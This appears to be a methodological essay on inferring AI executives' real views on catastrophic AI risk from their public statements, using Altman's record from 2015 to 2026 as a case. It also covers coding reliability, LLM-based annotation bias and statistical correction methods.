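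Public statements can show how much a leader's stated view changes with the audience, but not which version, if any, the leader believes. Suppose a leader always scores 1 before investors and 3 on podcasts about AI safety. The leader may believe 3 and soften it for investors, believe 1 and exaggerate it for the podcasts, or believe 2 and adjust in both directions. More public statements won't distinguish between these possibilities, because all three produce the same scores. A researcher needs another kind of evidence, such as a private record.

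### When the average falls but the belief doesn't

A researcher can find out whether a leader's belief has changed without knowing its true level. The most common mistake is to average everything the leader said each year.

The same leader might score 1 before investors and 3 on safety podcasts in both years. Investor events make up a quarter of the leader's appearances in the first year and three quarters in the second, when the company is raising money.

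| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of investor events | 25% | 75% |
| Share of safety podcasts | 75% | 25% |
| Average of all appearances | 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5 | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Investor events only | 1 | 1 |
| Safety podcasts only | 3 | 3 |
| Reweighted to half of each | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.0 |

The leader told each audience the same thing in both years, but the average falls by a full point on a five-level scale, and an analyst might wrongly report that the leader had lost interest in safety.

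To correct for this, researchers can compare investor events only with other investor events. Or they can calculate an average for each audience and combine the averages in a fixed mix, such as half and half, whatever the real mix was that year. The choice of mix changes the combined average (a mix of 25% investors gives 2.5 in both years), so researchers should choose it in advance and use it for every leader.

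A shifting mix of audiences can also hide a real change in belief. Suppose the leader becomes less worried, and the scores drop from 1 to 0 before investors and from 3 to 2 on podcasts. If investor events also fall from three quarters of appearances to one quarter, the average is 1.5 in both years (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 in the first and 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 2 in the second).

Reweighting fails if a leader stops talking to one of the audiences. If the leader appeared on no safety podcasts in the second year, only their statements to investors can be compared between the two years.

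### Altman from 2015 to 2026

Altman has talked about AI and extinction for longer than most lab leaders, and his tone has changed more than once. In December 2024, Lovely wrote that Altman had toned down his warnings as his company approached profitability. The later record makes that interpretation harder to defend.

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman was running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. He opened his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* by calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then said that other threats, such as an engineered virus, were "more certain to happen" but unlikely to kill everybody, so he ranked AI first for severity, not likelihood. The danger he described was misalignment, in which a machine that probably didn't hate people might still wipe them out while pursuing another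 goal that needed the same resources. He wrote that it "may not be possible" for humanity to survive such machines, and he found it hard to say whether they were ten or a hundred years away.

Altman wrote the post to frighten people. It was the first of two posts. He saved the remedies for the second and told readers who were already afraid to skip the first. In the model, his choice of topic raised the score.

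In June 2015, Sam Altman made his joke about the end of the world and great companies at a conference held by Airbnb. In the same interview, he said that if he were Barack Obama, he would commit "maybe $100 billion" to AI safety research (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). A coder should keep the two remarks together because the second suggests a real worry behind the joke.

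In May 2023 Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023) reported as a warning about humanity's survival. Six months later he told an interviewer that he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and that "we're heading towards the best world ever". These statements are compatible because the first is about what governments should prioritize and the second is about what he expects to happen. The 2015 post is also compatible with the second, since the greatest of several threats can still be unlikely. But he sounds far more hopeful than he did in 2015. This could be because he changed his mind after eight years of watching real systems develop, because he was speaking as the head of a company with customers, or because a single remark happened to be cheerful.

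Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) doesn't mention extinction, but Altman wrote that whole classes of jobs would disappear and that people needed to solve the safety issues. He also proposed a two-step plan that began with "Solve the alignment problem". The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thought Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summed up the essay's thesis as AI being "all upside", which isn't quite fair given those passages. A coder who searched for "extinction" would give the essay a 0, while one who read it would record misalignment, with no severity or probability.

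The 2015 post and the 2025 essay had different audiences, which complicates comparing them, even though Altman published both on his personal blog and chose both topics. An archived copy of the 2015 post shows 174 reader responses, and the 2025 essay has 7,445, more than 40 times as many. By 2025, his readers also included people deciding whether to invest in OpenAI or regulate it.

His vocabulary had changed as well. In 2015 he described a machine with the wrong goals killing everyone. In 2025 his example of misaligned AI was the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling against their own long-term interests. Coders would overstate the continuity if they matched the word "alignment" to the old fear, and overstate the change if they required a mention of death. Chance is the only explanation that fits poorly, because he had published a similarly upbeat essay, *The Intelligence Age*,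 nine months earlier. Lovely notes that the only downside that essay specified was upheaval in the job market.

Altman's tone changed again in the summer of 2026. In late July, on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, he said that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to protect itself. He also described the Hugging Face break-in as the first security incident he had felt viscerally. OKdiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026) gives both remarks in Spanish, so a coder should find the original audio before scoring them. In early September he warned G20 officials that some things would go very wrong in cybersecurity unless people moved fast, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. On 11 September he told Fortune, "We have not solved alignment," as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says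 Astra is no existential threat*. Three days later he wrote on X that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

The popular explanation that Altman was reacting to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic or to Amodei's essay cannot account for what he said in July, because Coxon resigned on 8 September and Amodei published the essay on the 12th. The evidence for a change of belief is stronger here than at any earlier point. Altman named the event that prompted it, calling the break-in the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy, and he gave similar warnings to investors, officials, business readers and the public. An audience effect could explain these warnings only if it pushed them in the same direction for all four groups. A question effect could still explain part of the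 change, since after July most interviewers were bound to ask about the break-in.

His sense of urgency seems to be what changed. He had already listed alignment as unfinished work in 2025, so his remark that nobody has solved it isn't new. There is also no sign that his probability of extinction rose, since he called it "very low" two weeks after the break-in. He also told Fortune that OpenAI's current model, Astra, was not an existential threat, and that people could keep control even as AI approached superintelligence. He is still far more hopeful that the problem can be solved than he was in 2015, when he wrote that survival might be impossible.

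| Change | Belief | Audience | Question or topic | Meaning of words | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to November 2023: from "greatest threat" to "best world ever" | Possible | Possible | Likely, since the 2015 post was about reasons for fear | Unlikely | Possible |
| 2023 to June 2025: extinction disappears | Possible | Likely | Likely, since he chose to write about benefits | Likely | Unlikely |
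| June 2025 to September 2026: he wants slower progress | Likely, about urgency | Unlikely as the whole cause | Likely in part | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 30 July to 11 September 2026: from "very low" to "unacceptable" | No evidence | Possible | Sufficient alone | Possible | Possible |

Altman says he has been consistent. He told Fortune he had had "almost a decade" to get ready for this moment. His account belongs in the record, but it is weak evidence because people tend to remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were.

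### Coding hedges

Executives usually qualify their claims about catastrophe, and a single score for the whole sentence loses either the claim or the qualification. The safest approach is to record the claim in one column and the qualification in another, with a note of which part of the claim it limits.

Altman's two best-known sentences from 2015 show why the note is necessary, because "probably" applies to something different in each. In February he applied it to AI's rank among the threats to humanity, so he could have written the sentence while putting the chance of extinction at 2%. In June he said AI would "probably, most likely" lead to the end of the world. There the word applies to the event itself, so anyone who took him literally would have to record a probability above 50%.

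| Altman's statement | Claim | Qualification | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Superhuman AI is the greatest threat to human existence | "probably" | The ranking |
| June 2015 | AI will lead to the end of the world | "probably, most likely"; joking tone | The event |
| Early September 2026, to the G20 | Some things will go very wrong in cybersecurity | Unless people act fast | The event, through a condition |
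| 14 September 2026 | People lose control of the future to AI | "could" | The event, with no lower limit |

"Could" and "will" need separate codes. A leader who says that AI could escape control is claiming only that it is possible, with no lower limit on the probability. Company lawyers like the word for that reason, and Anthropic's share prospectus relied on it. A leader who says that AI will escape control is making a forecast. Conditional forecasts, like the one Altman gave the G20, fall between the two and are of little use until the coder also records how likely the leader thinks the condition is. Altman was urging people to act fast, so presumably he thought they might not.

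A coder should also record which system the speaker means. Altman's remark that Astra poses no existential threat is about a product on sale, while his remark about losing control is about systems that may come later. Averaging the two remarks would give a moderate level of concern that he hasn't expressed about either.

A leader's refusal to give a number belongs under confidence. Altman told TMZ that anyone who put an exact number on doomsday must be better at statistics, or at predicting the future, than he was. His remark shows that he distrusts such estimates, but it is no reason to code his own estimate any lower than the "very low" the coder already has.

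His reply to Fortune about the 10% figure was mostly about how much risk people should tolerate. "Whether it's 10 or eight or six," he said, companies should avoid taking any of those risks, and he believed they could. This goes in the policy column, along with the similar answer OpenAI's witness gave in New York a few weeks later. According to Mint, he also said that OpenAI had not taken a 10% risk and would not. That puts an upper limit on the risk he attributes to his own company, but not on the risk he attributes to the whole industry.

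### Letting old statements fade

A statement from 2015 is poor evidence of what someone believes in 2026, but it is still some evidence, and any cut-off date would be arbitrary. An analyst can instead reduce a statement's weight gradually by halving it after each fixed period (the half-life), so that its weight is 0.5^(age ÷ half-life). The table shows the weights of three of Altman's statements in September 2026.

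| Statement | Age | Weight with a two-year half-life | Weight with a five-year half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine intelligence, part 1* | 11.6 years | 2% | 20% |
| "best world ever" interview | 2.8 years | 37% | 67% |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | 1.3 years | 65% | 84% |

Nobody knows the right half-life, and it probably varies between people. Zuckerberg, for example, seems to have held much the same view for a decade. A researcher should calculate the results with at least two values and report whether the conclusion depends on the choice. A major event is also a reason to weight earlier statements less. For example, anything a leader said about rogue agents before July 2026 predates some of the best evidence on the subject.

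The weights only make sense for estimating current beliefs. In an estimate of what Altman thought in 2015, the 2015 post should count in full. Lovely would bet that what the founders said a decade ago was close to their real views then, because they were not yet under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. If he's right, a dataset has to keep the oldest statements because they are the least distorted, even though it discounts them for being out of date.

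### What each suspicion predicts

Some people suspect that leaders exaggerate the danger, and others suspect that they play it down. In the model, both suspicions are claims about the audience effect, but they imply opposite directions. The table also includes the possibility that leaders mostly say what they think.

| Theory | In private, among colleagues | To investors, customers and the press | To lawmakers | As the company grows |
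|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear sells | Weaker warnings than in public | Strongest warnings | No clear prediction | Warnings begin, or get louder, once there is something to sell |
| Fear wins favourable rules | Weaker warnings than in public | No clear prediction | Strongest when binding rules are close | Warnings follow the legislative calendar |
| Leaders play the danger down | Strongest warnings | Weakest warnings | Weak warnings | Warnings fade |
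| Leaders say what they think | About the same everywhere | About the same | About the same | Warnings follow the evidence |

Every theory makes its clearest prediction about what leaders say in private, where there are the fewest records. All of them can explain isolated quotes. When Ars Technica mocked *The Gentle Singularity*, it described many of Altman's statements as more like "pitches" than attempts to think about the future, and others have said the same about his warnings. If hopeful and fearful statements both count as marketing, the marketing theory can be tested only by comparing what leaders say to different audiences.

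### Most big technology companies play it down

When Lovely wrote, nine of the ten most valuable companies in the world were technology firms, and nearly all were profiting from AI. He argued that if talk of extinction helped to sell AI, their chief executives should have been talking about it constantly. But he found that Musk was the only current head of such a company to say explicitly that AI threatened human existence.

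The other leaders either dismissed the risk or didn't address it. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Zuckerberg said "more hysterical". Jensen Huang told a New Yorker writer in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Andy Jassy of Amazon devoted part of his 2024 letter to shareholders to AI's benefits and didn't mention extinction. When a television interviewer asked Apple's Tim Cook directly about extinction, he called for regulation but didn't answer the question.

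Lovely also cites one piece of private evidence. According to *Genius Makers*, by the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to try to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg reportedly didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. If the account is right, at least one chief executive thought that frightening people about AI was bad for business.

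This is good evidence against the idea that the technology industry as a whole invented the fear, but weaker evidence about the labs whose leaders warn of catastrophe. Microsoft, Apple and Amazon had huge businesses to protect, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors that an unfinished technology would change the world. Frightening forecasts might help OpenAI and Anthropic but hurt the larger companies. A commenter on Lovely's essay made a similar point, noting that Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub had argued for leaving open-source AI alone while Microsoft's partner OpenAI argued for restricting the most powerful models. Lovely's sceptics may also simply believe what they say.

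His second claim, that the worried founders went quiet as their companies grew, has held up less well. It fitted the record to the end of 2024, when Amodei had just published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay on AI's benefits, written partly because people thought of him as a "doomer". But in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were much bigger and preparing to sell shares, both chief executives were warning more loudly than before, so investor pressure is evidently not the only influence on what they say.

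The argument that lab leaders stepped up their warnings to help sell shares fits Anthropic's timetable better than OpenAI's. Altman told Fortune that, with everything happening in safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and ruled out a share sale in 2026. Even this is ambiguous, because OpenAI had reportedly been considering a delay since June, when SpaceX's shares were falling. Investors may also dislike the warnings. Chipmakers' shares fell on 14 September, which OKdiario attributes to fear of a slowdown, although a slowdown would hurt chipmakers more than a lab that is already ahead.

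### Fear as a way to win soft rules

Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives drew attention to future disasters to put off regulation. He says they wanted present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, to look small and only their own companies to seem able to manage the technology. He compares them with cigarette makers, who used a different tactic. Tobacco executives met at a New York hotel in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research instead of denying that smoking was harmful.

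His evidence is mostly about timing. Policy documents from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 listed present risks but not the collapse of society. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and others called for a pause, but none of them observed it. By September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the words of the extinction statement. Moments later she praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed, and within months she was pushing to weaken the Act.

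The sequence is suggestive, but GPT-4 was released and Hinton left Google in the same months, and either event could have made politicians think about extinction. Kayser-Bril offers no internal document or witness. He thinks a secret agreement is unlikely and suggests that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it, which they could have done while believing it. The fact that the signatories didn't pause doesn't prove much either, because a lab that stopped alone would only have fallen behind.

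The audience test gives mixed results. Altman never used the word "extinction" in his Senate testimony in May 2023, which would have been the ideal moment if leaders were using it to steer lawmakers. Private emails between OpenAI's founders also show that they worried about AI before there were any rules to avoid. But Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which Lovely describes as the first real attempt at binding safety rules in the United States. Kayser-Bril would expect that opposition from companies that want people to fear AI but don't want laws governing it, while Lovely would also expect it from companies that don't want to be regulated at all.

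On the July podcast, Altman said he was terrified of a world in which people used real fears about AI to argue that only a small group should have it. He belongs to that small group, so he had a strong incentive to say this.

### Coxon on public and private speech

The most direct evidence that leaders soften their views comes from Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that this was not a marketing stunt. If anything, he wrote, many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", yet he hears the same people "express fear". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes the post only up to that point. A Turkish translation of the whole thread, in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, adds that they express this fear in private.

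Coxon was in a position to know, because he had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He also gave up his Anthropic equity to leave, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, so he wasn't trying to raise the value of shares he owned. But he wants the labs to slow down together, and readers are more likely to support that if they think the labs' leaders are secretly afraid.

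Coxon's colleagues confirmed part of what he said. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, said the sentiment was common among her peers, and Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June, said many researchers there felt the same. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of getting through safely. But these replies are about what researchers believe, and none describes a chief executive saying one thing to a journalist and another to staff. Zeteo was also looking for people who agreed with Coxon, so its list can't show how many didn't.

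Amodei also replied, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). This comes close to an endorsement from a chief executive, but the thread made several charges and he didn't say which he accepted. He could have meant the danger, the race between labs or the need to coordinate.

Coxon's thread also draws a distinction between the two companies that most reports left out. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks to civilisation, while those at Anthropic understood the risks well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. If that is accurate, it would be wrong to apply the same correction for softened public statements to both companies. The correction might be large for Anthropic's executives and close to zero for some of OpenAI's, whose public calm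 would be sincere.

Audience affects private statements too. Sounding worried can help someone fit in at an office full of people who worry about extinction, just as sounding sensible can help in a press interview. Lovely quotes an employee at one of the labs who had discussed the subject with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and found the concern usually genuine. Together with Coxon's account, this makes it unlikely that the warnings are a performance for outsiders, but it doesn't establish how much any particular executive holds back.

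Measuring that would require asking several former employees, separately, what a named executive said about the risk in a given month, and comparing their answers with that executive's interviews from the same month. Coxon names nobody and gives no dates, so his account should go into the dataset as secondhand evidence about executives in general. It justifies raising the top of the range for an individual leader, but not changing the score for that leader's public statements.

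## Content analysis by human coders and language models

Comparing what a leader tells investors with what the same leader tells lawmakers requires scoring every answer by the same rules, which social scientists call content analysis. People have done this by hand for decades, and language models can now do it in seconds. Either way, the researcher needs evidence that the scores depend on what the leader said, not on which person or model assigned them.

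### From a draft codebook to published labels

1. Draft the codebook. Each code needs a definition, an example that fits and a near miss that doesn't.
2. Pilot it on about 50 passages that won't count towards the results, and rewrite any rule the coders find unclear.
3. Give two people the same 100 new passages to code independently, with the speakers' names removed.
4. Measure how often they agree.
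5. Read the passages they disagreed on, revise the rules and repeat the test on new passages. Repeating it on the old ones would mostly show that the coders remember the discussion.
6. Code the rest. The coders can divide the work, but both should code about one passage in ten, so that the researcher notices if their standards drift apart.
7. Publish the passages and the labels, including the labels each coder gave before they discussed anything.

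Copyright may rule out publishing whole transcripts. In that case the dataset can include a short quote, a link and a time stamp.

### Cohen's kappa on 100 passages

Suppose two coders label 100 passages. They label a passage "risk" if the speaker says, in their own voice, that AI could cause a catastrophe, and "no risk" otherwise.

| | Second coder: risk | Second coder: no risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
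| First coder: risk | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First coder: no risk | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 passages, so their agreement is 0.80. But two people who assigned labels at random would agree on some passages too. Each coder uses "risk" for 30% of passages, so by chance both would choose "risk" 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of the time and "no risk" 0.70 × 0.70 = 49% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement the coders achieved:

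kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote a standard textbook on content analysis, advised researchers to rely on data only if agreement beyond chance reaches 0.80, and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. His thresholds were meant for his own measure, alpha, which is 0.53 here, almost the same as the kappa of 0.52. Agreement this low justifies another round of revision, but not a published claim about which passages contain warnings. At least one coder chose "risk" for 40 passages, but both chose it for only 20 of them, so whether a particular answer by Altman counted as a warning could easily depend on who read it. The overall share is more reliable, since both coders arrived at 30%.

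Kappa doesn't show whether one coder is stricter than the other. If the first coder had chosen "risk" for all 20 disputed passages, that coder would have found 40 warnings and the second only 20, yet kappa would have risen slightly, to 0.55. Researchers should therefore publish the whole table with the kappa.

Most executives seldom mention catastrophe, so two coders can agree almost all the time by choosing "no risk". If both choose "risk" for the same 2 passages out of 100, and each chooses it alone for 2 others, they agree on 96% of passages, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.48. A raw agreement figure, such as the 90% that Walker and colleagues required for presidential speeches, is hard to interpret without knowing how common each code was.

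### What automated methods miss

The simplest automated method is to count words from a list, such as "extinction" and "catastrophe". A supervised classifier learns from passages that people have labelled and then labels new ones. A researcher can also prompt a language model with the codebook and a passage and ask for a label, which requires few or no labelled examples.

Word counts work well when the question is only whether a text mentions a subject. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* searched company filings for terms such as "machine learning", then checked 385 of the matches by hand. All but two were about AI. The check couldn't show how many relevant passages the search missed, because nobody read the passages without a match.

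A leader's attitude is much harder to detect than the subject being discussed. The table shows four kinds of passage in which the attitude is easy to misread. The third example is invented.

| Passage | Word count | Supervised classifier | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation: Altman's "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | Counts "extinct" as a warning | Makes the same mistake if "extinct" mostly appeared in warnings during training | Usually spots the denial, but may conclude that he sees no danger at all |
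| Irony: Altman's 2015 joke about the end of the world and great companies | Counts a serious forecast | Has no way to hear the audience laugh | May treat the whole answer as a joke and lose the worry in it |
| Quoting an opponent: "The doomers keep saying AI will kill us all" | Counts the speaker as alarmed | Tends to follow the alarming words | Usually right, unless the excerpt starts after "saying" |
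| Conditional claim: Altman telling the G20 that some things will go very wrong unless people act fast | Ignores "unless" | Often ignores it too | May record a forecast and drop the condition |

Classifiers also learn accidental patterns. If most of the alarming passages in the training set came from Musk, a classifier might treat a mention of rockets as a sign of alarm. Prompted models handle ordinary grammar best, but their mistakes are harder to predict, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong label look convincing.

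### Disclosure, rhetoric and argument

Most large-scale coding of statements about AI risk has examined companies. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* covered more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US companies. The share that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Two researchers independently coded a sample to develop categories, and the study then applied them to 444 sentences from 50 companies. Legal and competitive risks came up most often. Regulators were also pressing companies to disclose more about AI, so the rise in mentions doesn't measure how much more worried executives became.

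*Unmitigated?* used a language model to analyze 539 documents collected for the 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. The model coded each relevant passage for 24 kinds of risk, and people reviewed every classification. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged a risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged a risk of misalignment.

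These figures measure disclosure, not what the companies' leaders believe. The sample also left out private companies, which at the time included OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the labs whose leaders have said the most about catastrophic risk.

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied 75 safety documents from three companies that make chatbots. They used critical discourse analysis, a method that examines how language gives some people authority over others. They found that the documents presented risk as urgent and wide-ranging, and spread responsibility for safety among companies, users and governments while leaving it unclear who was accountable. These results describe rhetoric and don't show how worried the chief executives are. The findings can still help a coder recognise a company's standard phrases, which are weak evidence of what the person repeating them believes.

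*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides the closest thing to a large dataset on individuals' views. It covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which guests including Altman and LeCun have talked about AI for hours. Language models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks, then extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. At each step, a DeepSeek model and an Anthropic model worked separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their answers with the source and made the final decision. Of the 1,943 conclusions extracted, 209 concerned existential risk (106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral).

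The models then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and judged 82% of the pairs incompatible. About two-thirds of the disagreements were over forecasts or causal claims, and only 11% were over values. For instance, LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks an existential mistake allows no second chance. Those premises belong under timing and solvability in a belief profile, since a label of "optimist" or "pessimist" would omit them.

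A single remark can be both optimistic and pessimistic. Koçak and colleagues cite the roboticist Sergey Levine, who said that current dangers came more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from systems being too capable. They coded this remark as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about reliability.

A belief profile based on these results would need to exclude premises that the guests never stated. In 76% of cases the argument depended on at least one such premise, which the models supplied by assuming that the guest meant to be coherent. This helps to map a debate, but in a profile it would fill gaps with guesses. Koçak and colleagues mark which premises are implicit, so a researcher can leave them out. The study also found that guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic. They may be less worried or more careful about what they say, or Fridman may invite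 more optimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about the reason, and note that what people argue in public need not match their private reasoning.

The checks on the models were encouraging but incomplete. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, compared with 98 of 109 in a review of an earlier version. But the students checked the arguments against model-written summaries, so they could not have caught mistakes in the summaries. Both reviews also used the same 30 summaries, and new ones would have been a stronger test.

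Agreement among the models needs the same correction for chance as agreement among people. All three models gave the same verdict on 86% of the existential-risk pairs, but they would have agreed on 56% (0.82³ + 0.18³) if each had answered "incompatible" at random 82% of the time. The third model had also seen the other two models' answers, so the 86% is even weaker evidence that the models agree independently.

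### How the choice of model and prompt can produce a finding

When a researcher labels text with a language model, the choice of model or prompt can change the study's conclusion. Social scientists call the resulting errors large language model (LLM) hacking, even when they are unintentional. To find out how common these errors are, researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, using 18 models and several prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, to see whether the models' labels led to the same conclusions as human labels.

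| Error, judged against human labels | How often GPT-4o made it | How often at least one model and prompt made it |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where there is none | 26% | 94% |
| Misses a real difference | 32% | 98% |
| Finds a significant difference in the wrong direction | 4% | 68% |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had the lowest overall error rate. It led to the wrong conclusion (26 + 32 + 4) ÷ 2 = 31% of the time, with equal weight given to hypotheses with and without a real difference. The smallest models were wrong about half the time. The last column shows what a dishonest researcher could achieve by trying every combination and reporting the most convenient result. Even using only the seven best models, the researcher could have reported a difference in 70% of the cases where none existed.

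High accuracy didn't prevent these errors. On one task, a model scored 93% on a standard measure of labelling quality but led to wrong conclusions half the time. This can happen when mistakes fall mostly on one side of a comparison. Suppose a model wrongly marks 10% of Altman's answers to investors as alarmed and makes no mistakes on an equal number of answers to lawmakers. It is 95% accurate overall but creates a false 10-point difference between the audiences.

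Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but the problem may remain. Increasing the size of Meta's Llama models from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reduced the error rate only from 37% to 32%.

Even an honest researcher can produce a false finding by adjusting a prompt until the results look sensible. If each of ten prompts had an independent 5% chance of showing a false change in a leader's views, the chance of at least one false change would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers can guard against this by writing down the models, prompts and statistical test before labelling anything, then running every combination and reporting all the results.

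*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter safeguard, in which researchers commit to their analysis before the model they will use is released, so they can't adjust the prompt to suit it. In the paper's test, seven combinations of settings had produced a false result on an existing model, and six of them failed to reproduce it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

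### The speaker's reputation and the model's own estimate

Language models are trained on a lot of text about people like Altman, Musk and LeCun, so a model that recognises the speaker may code the person's reputation instead of the passage. For example, it might label "we have to be careful with this technology" as concern if the sentence is attributed to Amodei but not if it is attributed to LeCun. The closest evidence is from politics, where *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) repeated an experiment in which party names had influenced how people judged political statements, and found that the names also influenced models' labels.

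The simplest test of whether a model's labels depend on who is speaking is to remove the speaker's name, along with company and product names, and see whether the labels change. A neutral description such as "the head of an AI lab" is better than a blank, because the name sometimes supplies necessary context, such as whether "we" means OpenAI or humanity. Even without the name, the model may recognize a famous line like "Lights out for all of us". To check whether this matters, the researcher can ask the model in a separate session who said each passage, then compare its labels for the passages it identified with its labels for the rest. This comparison also needs human labels, because some lines may be famous for being alarming, and the model's labels could differ for that reason alone.

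Swapping names measures the effect more directly. Suppose a model marks 30% of a set of passages as expressing concern when no name is attached, 36% when they carry Amodei's name and 22% when they carry LeCun's. The text is identical, so the 14-point gap comes entirely from the names. Researchers could not then distinguish a real 14-point difference between the two men's statements from the model's bias. Human coders know these reputations too, so they also need passages without names.

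Different models also give similar answers when asked how dangerous AI is. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers to estimate the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90% of their estimates ran from 0% to 70%. The models chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

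Kauk warns that "model outputs are not beliefs" and thinks the models' answers probably reflect published estimates and the choices developers made in training. Those answers could still affect how a model codes leaders' statements. If a leader says only that the danger is serious, a model asked for a number might give one near 10%. If the leader gives no cause, the model might give misalignment. Kauk didn't test for this. A researcher can do so by including passages for which the correct answer is "unstated", such as Pichai's remark about humanity losing control of its technology, and counting how often the model gives a different answer.

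Repeating the coding with other models and prompts exposes mistakes specific to one model or prompt, but is much less likely to expose an assumption they all share. In Kauk's study, 221 of the 241 models chose loss of control in most of their runs. If five models all code a vague warning as misalignment, their agreement may reflect that shared tendency more than the passage itself. Researchers need human labels to find such an error.

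### Correcting the labels with a hand-coded sample

Human labels can also correct a model's average error, even if nobody knows what caused it. Suppose a model labels 30% of 5,000 passages as expressing concern. The researcher then draws 200 of the 5,000 at random for people to code.

| | Hand coding: concerned | Hand coding: not concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: concerned | 44 | 20 | 64 |
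| Model: not concerned | 4 | 132 | 136 |
| Total | 48 | 152 | 200 |

In this sample, the model marks 64 of the 200 passages (32%) as concerned and the hand coders mark 48 (24%), 8 points lower. Subtracting that gap from the model's 30% for all 5,000 passages gives an estimate of 22%.

The 8-point gap is uncertain because it comes from only 200 passages. The model and the hand coders disagree on 24 of them (12%), so the standard error of the gap is √((0.12 − 0.08²) ÷ 200), or 2.4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected share is therefore about 17% to 27%. The 200 hand-coded passages alone would give 24%, with a wider interval of about 18% to 30%. Without the model, coders would have to code about 320 passages, or 120 more, to match the corrected estimate's precision.

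This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to calculate valid confidence intervals this way without assuming anything about the quality of the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version in which the researcher chooses how much weight, λ, to put on the model:

estimate = λ × (model's average on the full set) + average over the sample of (hand label − λ × model label)

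A weight of 1 gives the 22% above, while a weight of 0 ignores the model and gives 24%. The best weight for these numbers is about 0.66, which gives 22.7% and a slightly narrower interval. A better model should get more weight, and it reduces the amount of hand coding needed. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software for calculating how many passages to code by hand.

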